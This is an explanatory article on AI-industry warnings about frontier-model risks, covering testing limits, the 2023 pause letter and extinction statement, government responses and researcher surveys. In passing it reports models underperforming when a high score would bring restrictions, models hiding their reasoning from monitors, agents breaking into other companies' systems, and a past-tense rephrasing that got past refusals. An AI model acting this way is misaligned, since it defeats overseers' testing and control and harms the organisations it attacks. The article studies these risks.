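# Warnings from within the AI industry about the known and unknown risks of advanced AI

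## Known risks, unknown risks and the ways AI developers warn of them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A few frontier companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, executives, researchers and former employees of these companies have publicly warned that the technology could do grave harm. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI did so within days of one another in September 2026, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

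The warnings are hard to assess. The speakers fear some harms that have already happened on a small scale and others that they cannot measure or cannot yet identify. Their money, careers and reputations also depend on what the public believes.

### How companies build and test a frontier model

Nobody writes out the steps a frontier model follows to answer a question, as a programmer does for ordinary software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how models get their abilities from data instead.

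Developers first gather and clean an enormous collection of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model receives a passage of text and guesses the next word. An algorithm compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips repeat this for weeks or months. The model learns some grammar, chemistry and programming without being explicitly taught them, because each helps it predict text.

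Post-training makes the model usable. In reinforcement learning, human raters or automatic checks, such as running code to see whether it works, score the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser, a memory and a filter for harmful requests. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is called an agent.

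In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Developers therefore learn what a model can do much as an outsider would, by trying it. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and ask people to act as attackers (red-teaming). These tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way or stopped too soon. Reading the model's weights does not settle the matter either, because the model spreads what it has learned across so many of them that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

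Behavior is even harder to assess. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so watching the agent succeed could not have shown which one it had learned. Another group tuned language models to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

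Testing has also become less reliable as models improve, because they now often recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by monitoring their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it answers, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on these notes less and less.

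### Three kinds of risk

A known risk is a harm that people have observed, in use or in tests, and whose cause they can describe. One example is fabrication, as when a chatbot asked for a reference supplies one that does not exist. The broad cause is known. Training a model to predict the next word rewards plausible text and only partly rewards true text. Developers can count the fabrications, and can reduce them by having the model look facts up in a database.

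An unknown risk is a harm that developers cannot yet measure or rule out, or have not yet thought of. Those are different predicaments.

AI help with making biological weapons is a known risk, but there is no reliable way to measure it. In 2025 several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help toward such a weapon, and released them with extra safeguards. A decisive experiment would require attempting some of the dangerous work, and nobody is sure how far practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, would stop a novice even with a model's help.

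The only examples anyone can give of unknown risks are ones that have since been discovered. For instance, companies had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers found that rephrasing a request in the past tense, which presumably few people had tested, could get around the refusal.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid the ground for today's models, left Google to talk about the danger of AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Risk and uncertainty* includes televised remarks on his warning by Gillian Hadfield, who directed a research institute at the University of Toronto and also advised OpenAI on policy. Hadfield took Hinton's point to be that there is "so much uncertainty about the way these systems behave" that people should study them before pressing on, not that he knew AI threatened human existence. Because this warning concerns unknown risks, the absence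 of a catastrophe so far does not refute it. It can be answered only by learning how the systems behave.

Regulators need a different kind of rule for each kind of risk. A rule on fabrication can set a maximum error rate on a set of test questions. Until help with weapons can be measured, a rule on it has to say whether the company must show that the model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. The only protections available against harms that nobody has imagined are general ones, such as the means to shut a system off, limits on what it can reach and a duty to report whatever goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may turn out useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

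### The harms developers name

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns of loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Unreliable behavior in critical uses should also be on this list, though executives give it less space in their essays.

Forecasts that AI would be misused for cyberattacks have largely come true. Bengio and colleagues found that by late 2025 criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose models in their operations. By September 2026, Pachocki was describing models as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. The same essay acknowledges that defenders need strong models too, which Pachocki sees as the best argument for continuing to train smarter ones quickly.

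Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as the coin-collecting agent did on a small scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This would require a system with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, judged that AI systems still lacked the necessary abilities. Nine months later, Amodei was less reassuring. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Amodei argued in the essay that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. Both executives connect the danger with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Abilities might then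 grow faster than anyone's understanding of them.

Outside analysts disagree sharply about these risks. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype around threats to humanity's existence was out of proportion to their likelihood. Other skeptics objected that such warnings are usually vague and hypothetical. They are, but vagueness alone doesn't show whether a danger is real, since one would expect it in warnings about an identified but unmeasured danger as well as in baseless ones.

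An unreliable AI system can kill people by making a mistake in a critical setting, even without an attacker or an unintended aim. Developers can lower failure rates, but according to Bengio and colleagues, no technique yet makes systems reliable enough for critical fields. Economic disruption, unlike the other risks, could result from AI working exactly as its makers intend. Early evidence, up to late 2025, showed no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

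### High-stakes deployment

A high-stakes deployment is the use of an AI system where failure could kill people or do large or irreversible damage. The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, depending largely on how critical the surrounding systems are, what it can access, and which actions it has permission to take.

Military use of a model is high-stakes when it selects targets for a weapon, because nobody can take back a strike, but not when it helps a soldier write letters home. In a hospital, a wrong answer can reach a patient before a doctor notices it. Models have beaten physicians at diagnosis in some simulated settings, but a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. On a power grid, one bad command could cut off a region,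 and if many utilities relied on the same model, one fault could hit them all together.

An AI company's own research also matters here because it produces the next model. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents at OpenAI had taken over much of the troubleshooting that internal teams used to do for researchers, and that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. The company said that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs that agents completed successfully, a person had stepped in at least once. A flaw that those people missed could carry over into the next model, and outsiders know especially little about the systems that companies use internally.

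Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that a frontier model will avoid a specific harmful behavior. A regulator can demand a low error rate on a set of test cases, but no one can yet prove that the rate will hold in a hospital ward or a control room.

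### What a warning costs the speaker

Insiders' warnings matter because insiders know things the public does not, but this also makes the warnings hard for the public to check. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. As *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarizes, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such statements become less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, until they convey nothing. Cheap talk can still inform when interests are close enough, and a good track record or repeated dealings can make a speaker credible, according to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

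Failing that, a speaker can make a warning more credible by sacrificing something. Political scientists worked out this reasoning for threats between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that others have no reason to believe someone with a motive to bluff, unless that person makes a sacrifice a bluffer would not accept. So one useful question about any warning is whether someone who did not believe it would have made the same sacrifice.

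In a 2023 brief on AI, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sorted the costs a speaker can take on into four kinds. The first is tying hands, which means making a public promise that would be embarrassing or worse to break. Sunk costs are incurred at the start. Installment costs come later, as with years of outside verification. Reducible costs are incurred up front but can be earned back. Warnings from the AI industry have taken at least eight forms, and their costs vary considerably.

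| Form | What the speaker pays | What weakens it as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | A signature; for an employee, perhaps some standing at work | Many signers share the cost, and not all agree with every line |
| Testimony to lawmakers | Public questioning; legal penalties for knowing falsehoods | The penalties cover lies, not bad forecasts |
| Resignation | Salary, often company shares, and access to the work | The speaker no longer sees what the company does next |
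| Leak | Possible dismissal and legal action | Readers cannot tell who is speaking or why |
| Risk report | Weaknesses become visible to rivals, customers and courts | The company usually picks the tests and the redactions |
| Withheld release | Revenue and market share | It also advertises the model's power |
| Essay | Little, unless it contains a promise | The author chooses the terms |
| Company filing | Legal liability for misleading investors | The same liability encourages firms to list every conceivable risk |

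Resignation is the clearest sunk cost here, since the employee loses the salary whether or not the warning proves right. A withheld release comes closer to a reducible cost, because the company can sell the model later or sell a restricted version. Essays require little sacrifice, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's public stance has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. But in the same essay, he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. That promise ties the company's hands now, and keeping it will carry a cost for as long as it lasts.

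What a speaker sacrifices to give a warning is a poor guide to its credibility when the speaker also stands to gain. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors how good the model is, and strict rules may burden small rivals more than the large firm that asks for them. Outsiders would have to weigh such gains against the speaker's losses, and they can rarely estimate either. Even a heavy net loss shows only that the speaker is sincere, and sincere experts can be wrong about a technology that they themselves describe as poorly understood. A risk report with test data may be better evidence of whether the danger is real than a resignation without any.

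In November 2026, Mills (2026) used leaks from more than two dozen sources to report, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safe to release. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models. The companies' replies gave the story a little support. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The employees who talked presumably risked their jobs, and a single private grudge is unlikely to explain so many sources. They told Mills about models that hide their reasoning from human monitors, but the story includes no test results that would let outsiders judge how often this happens or how serious it is.

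## The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for the regulation of AI, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause. But in May the heads of three frontier companies signed a statement that named extinction as a risk of AI, and by November governments had responded with voluntary commitments from AI companies, a presidential order and an international declaration.

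### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22 and became public about a week later. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every major developer. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

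The institute mainly argued that developers did not understand what they were making. It described "an out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control." Alongside this unknown risk, it listed more definite ones, such as a flood of propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs. It also quoted OpenAI, which had written that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point," and argued that this point had come.

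During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Nobody can yet give that assurance in 2026, so a pause that depended on it would have lasted far longer than six months. Governments, meanwhile, were to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research.

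Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers at the launch, including Elon Musk and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed. By August 2026 the institute counted 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some early signatures were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute then began verifying new signers.

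Musk's part in the letter gave critics another reason for suspicion. He had cofounded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and a pause would have held the company back. His foundation was also the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. People at the leading labs had the most direct knowledge of the strongest models, but few of them signed the letter, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

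### What the signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a university course, they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had put much hope in a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line," and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

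Most of these signatories wanted attention, though from different people. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators and remarked that a thousand signatures would change nothing without them. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some justification for being cautious. That matters because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Many signatories talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies than about extinction.

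Several objected to the way the industry releases its products. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, pointed out that a civil engineer with a new idea for a bridge does not build one and let the public try it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that developers usually release software, see what goes wrong and revise it. He feared that with AI there might be something people had only one chance to get right.

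Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and the views of 37 early signers cannot represent those of thousands. Still, the replies are a good reason not to treat the number of signatures as a count of experts who expected catastrophe, or even wanted a pause. The signers who replied did agree that AI was developing too fast and that the market alone should not govern it.

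### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

On May 1, 2023, Geoffrey Hinton confirmed that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*. He wanted to speak without considering the effect on the company, but denied that he had left to criticize Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly."

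DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports Hinton's reasons. He feared convincing fakes, lost jobs and "bad actors." He used to think that AI might become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years, or even later, but he no longer thought it was that far away. He found it frightening to imagine another five years of progress like the last five. He did not want scientists to expand AI further until they knew whether they could control it.

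Hinton was a part-time employee aged 75, so he probably gave up less by resigning than a younger colleague would have. But he was also casting doubt on the value of his life's work, which few people do for publicity. His sincerity was more convincing than his evidence, which was mostly a trend that anyone could see and his expert judgment about where it led.

Hinton also signed the next warning, a 22-word statement released on May 30 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. This time the organizers confirmed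 each signature by email or personal contact.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message, and that experts who disagreed about remedies could still sign a single sentence. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

Few people from the leading labs signed the March letter, which would have required their employers to stop work. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the May statement, including the heads of three of those labs, but it required nothing of anyone, so signing it was weak evidence of commitment. The statement still made it harder to claim that only outsiders and a few eccentrics took extinction seriously. It offered no evidence, probability or account of how extinction would come about,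 so readers had little to go on besides the signatories' names.

### What governments and companies did

Altman had already made a more specific request on May 16, when he proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities," with testing inside and outside the company before release. He did not specify the threshold.

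Altman also told the senators that OpenAI could not foresee every abuse or failure of a model. His remedy, nearly the opposite of a pause, was to release models to gradually larger groups, watch what happened and correct the problems. This is sensible when early failures are small, but it gives much less protection when the first failure could be the disaster, as Rosman feared, or when the damage happens inside the company before release.

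Congress never created the agency. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged the country to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long." Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony, but acknowledged that the hearing had a different focus.

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight points that President Joe Biden's administration set out in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

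Biden went further on October 30 with an executive order that required leading AI companies to share safety test results for powerful systems with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Unlike a licensing system, the order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

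Two days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. China and the United States both joined the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the participants recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They gave much the same reason as the pause letter, that people did not fully understand frontier models' capabilities and so could not easily predict them. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but set no limits on developers. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and a minister told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report.

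Most of this still exists in 2026, but the compulsory part ended when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The US AI Safety Institute was set up at the same time as the order but had a separate legal foundation, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Its apparent successor, CAISSI, was still operating in October 2026, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a new test of chemistry risks. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models. Bengio's report became the *International AI Safety Report*.

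The White House commitments also survived the change of president, but it is hard to tell how much they achieved. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. But the White House had set up no way to check, so the public cannot tell whether those companies kept their promises.

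Trump's administration later also turned to voluntary measures. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that it had completed plans in August 2026 for voluntary tests of leading models' hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The framework was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

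### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The first source in the pause letter's notes is a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots," on the dangers of large language models. Its four listed authors rejected the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that imaginary "powerful digital minds" were drawing attention away from harms that companies were already causing. They named worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

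They also objected to describing models as minds, arguing that this treats the model as the responsible party when responsibility belongs to the people who build it. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

The extinction statement drew the same criticism. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

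Gebru and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter mentioned propaganda and job losses, and it called for developers to be liable for the harm their systems cause. A letter can still distract readers from the present harms it mentions, and researchers can test whether this happens.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was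 within ten years and how much it would matter.

People who read the extinction stories rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones throughout. One result in the second experiment did suggest that the extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, because they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

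This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants read five news items once, and years of coverage may affect people differently. Participants could also worry about both kinds of harm at once, whereas a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

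The policies of 2023 provide mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. The White House commitments covered bias, privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content as well as biological and cyber risks, so present harms were still on the agenda. But the companies did not promise to disclose their training data, a central demand of Gebru and colleagues. Talk of extinction may have helped the companies avoid that promise, though they also had commercial and legal reasons to keep the data secret and would presumably have resisted disclosure anyway.

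Critics also charge that frightening stories about AI attract investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success brought in the money, and the faster development that followed made more people afraid.

### Would a pause have helped in 2023?

Amodei signed the extinction statement but did not argue for slowing AI development until 2026. In his September essay, he writes that a pause "made little sense back then," because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn how to control stronger systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn plenty about what goes wrong by studying current models.

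A person can consistently think that a danger is grave and that it is too early to study it. But a signatory of the pause letter could answer that Amodei's argument concerns only alignment research, and that much of the work planned for the pause did not need stronger models. Lawmakers could have written liability rules and set up a regulator while GPT-4 was the best model available. Many of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec reached were worried about misinformation and fraud, which did not depend on future models either.

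Six months would have been very little time to set up oversight. Biden's executive order on AI came seven months after the letter, and the next president revoked it on his first day in office. Rules written around GPT-4 might also have missed the dangers of agents, which hardly existed yet. But if Amodei is right that slowing down becomes useful only once models can deceive people and attack computers, it would be dangerous to reach that point without inspectors, agreed tests and a regulator. These take years to build, so governments would have to start before the models seemed worth studying.

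## What AI researchers say in surveys, and who disagrees

People who sign open letters or resign in protest may be more worried than colleagues who keep quiet. Surveys are the best check on this, and they suggest that most AI researchers see some risk of catastrophe, but that in 2023 only about a third wanted AI to develop more slowly.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, the research group AI Impacts emailed a survey to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers.

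When asked to imagine AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, 68 percent of respondents thought a good outcome for humanity was more likely than a bad one. But 58 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That included almost half of the optimists.

Researchers disagreed more about what to do. Seventy percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose one slower than the current pace and 38 percent chose a faster one. Much of the field therefore agreed with the company heads who called extinction a serious risk in May 2023. The call that March for a six-month pause probably lacked such broad support, although preferring slower progress is not quite the same as supporting a pause.

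### How the wording changed the answers

Every respondent estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome as part of a general question about AI's long-run effects. Most also received one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
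| Chance of the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance of the same because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because the general risk includes the narrower one. Yet the people who estimated the narrower risk gave higher numbers, perhaps because a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The general question had the lowest mean, even though it covered more kinds of disaster and assumed that very powerful AI would exist. It required people to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them of the alternatives.

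The choice between median and mean matters even more. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 53 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, but the mean is 16.2 percent because two high answers pull it up. The first question in the table has the same median and mean. A journalist could truthfully report either that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe or that researchers on average see about a one-in-six chance. Neither figure measures the risk itself, but the median better describes ordinary opinion in the field. The mean might be more useful to a regulator who has no idea which researchers are right and so gives each estimate equal weight.

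Forecasts of timing were even less reliable. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but the same chance of outperforming them at all occupations only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years.

### Who answers, and to what question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." If many other skeptics also declined, the results would overstate the field's concern.

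AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) gives a fairly strong reply. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. About 95 percent of the people who started the survey finished it, so the questions on extinction can't have driven many away. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. They are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn people about AI.

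The sample also underrepresents industry researchers, and this gap matters more for judging warnings from inside the industry. They were only 61 percent as likely to respond as invited researchers in general. Those who did respond had the same 5 percent median as academics, but few of them would have worked on the strongest models.

Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results when organizers do less to limit it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at around 50 percent before the event began, while researchers asked nearly the same question had given a median of 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, but it also answered more than two years after the researchers, following a great deal of progress in AI.

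When a survey asks an open question, few researchers may name extinction as their main worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey in which researchers described their concerns in their own words. Only 3 percent were most worried about existential risk, and it was not among the top ten concerns. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and worry more about something that is already happening. The most widespread concern in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was false information, which 86 percent of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Executives who talk mainly about extinction therefore do not represent most researchers' main concerns, even if most researchers do not dismiss the danger.

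### What has changed since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 5 percent figure that people still quote dates from a time when AI agents hardly worked. In September 2026, Fortune used an even older figure, noting that the risk estimate of Evan Hubinger, known for alignment research at Anthropic, was close to the 10 percent that a typical researcher had given for loss of control in 2022.

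Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for a smaller, more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier companies, and four others used to. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, often because they thought it would speed up all the others.

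Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, since people inside the labs had seen many arguments about what AI could not do turn out to be false. Others suggested that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics also face pressure, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

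All of these explanations may be partly true, and 25 interviews are not enough to determine how much each one matters. The researchers invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal networks, including a training program for AI safety research. The interviews are better evidence of how insiders reason than of how many hold each view.

Outside of surveys, more than 1,300 staff at frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for the means to slow automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) suggests that they made up roughly 4 percent of staff, and a much higher share of the best-known researchers. That is far more open support than the pause letter received from the leading labs, but the letter doesn't reveal what the rest think. Some may disagree, and others may agree but fear for their jobs.

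People outside AI companies are also worried about how governments are handling AI. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026 and found that most thought AI governance was failing. The experts were not specifically AI researchers, and their main worries included lost jobs, damage to democracy and regulatory capture.

### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that their opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

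The two groups also differed in what they had read. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a system with almost any goal will have reason to pursue certain other goals, such as staying switched on, because it needs them to achieve the first. The idea is central to the case for worrying about loss of control, but 63 percent of respondents had either never heard the term or had only heard it. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that concept well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

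Some skepticism may come from not knowing the research, as Field suggests, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether respondents think catastrophic risks are overstated. The link could also exist because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field gave respondents short texts on AI risk, their opinions barely changed.

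Some skeptics had clearly thought about the arguments and found them weak. One objected to extrapolating past trends, pointing out that if transistors kept shrinking forever, they would become smaller than physics allows. Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways." Forty-three percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so many must have believed both.

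### What a probability is worth

AI researchers call a personal estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe "p(doom)." As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, there is no standard method for calculating it, and people disagree about what counts as doom. Some include only extinction, while others also include a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilization. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from zero for Yann LeCun, through about 50 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The paper divides the risk into four component probabilities, which makes it easier to see where two people disagree. But the components are also guesses, and the paper does not predict the total.

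The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which looks more precise than it is when expressed as a percentage.

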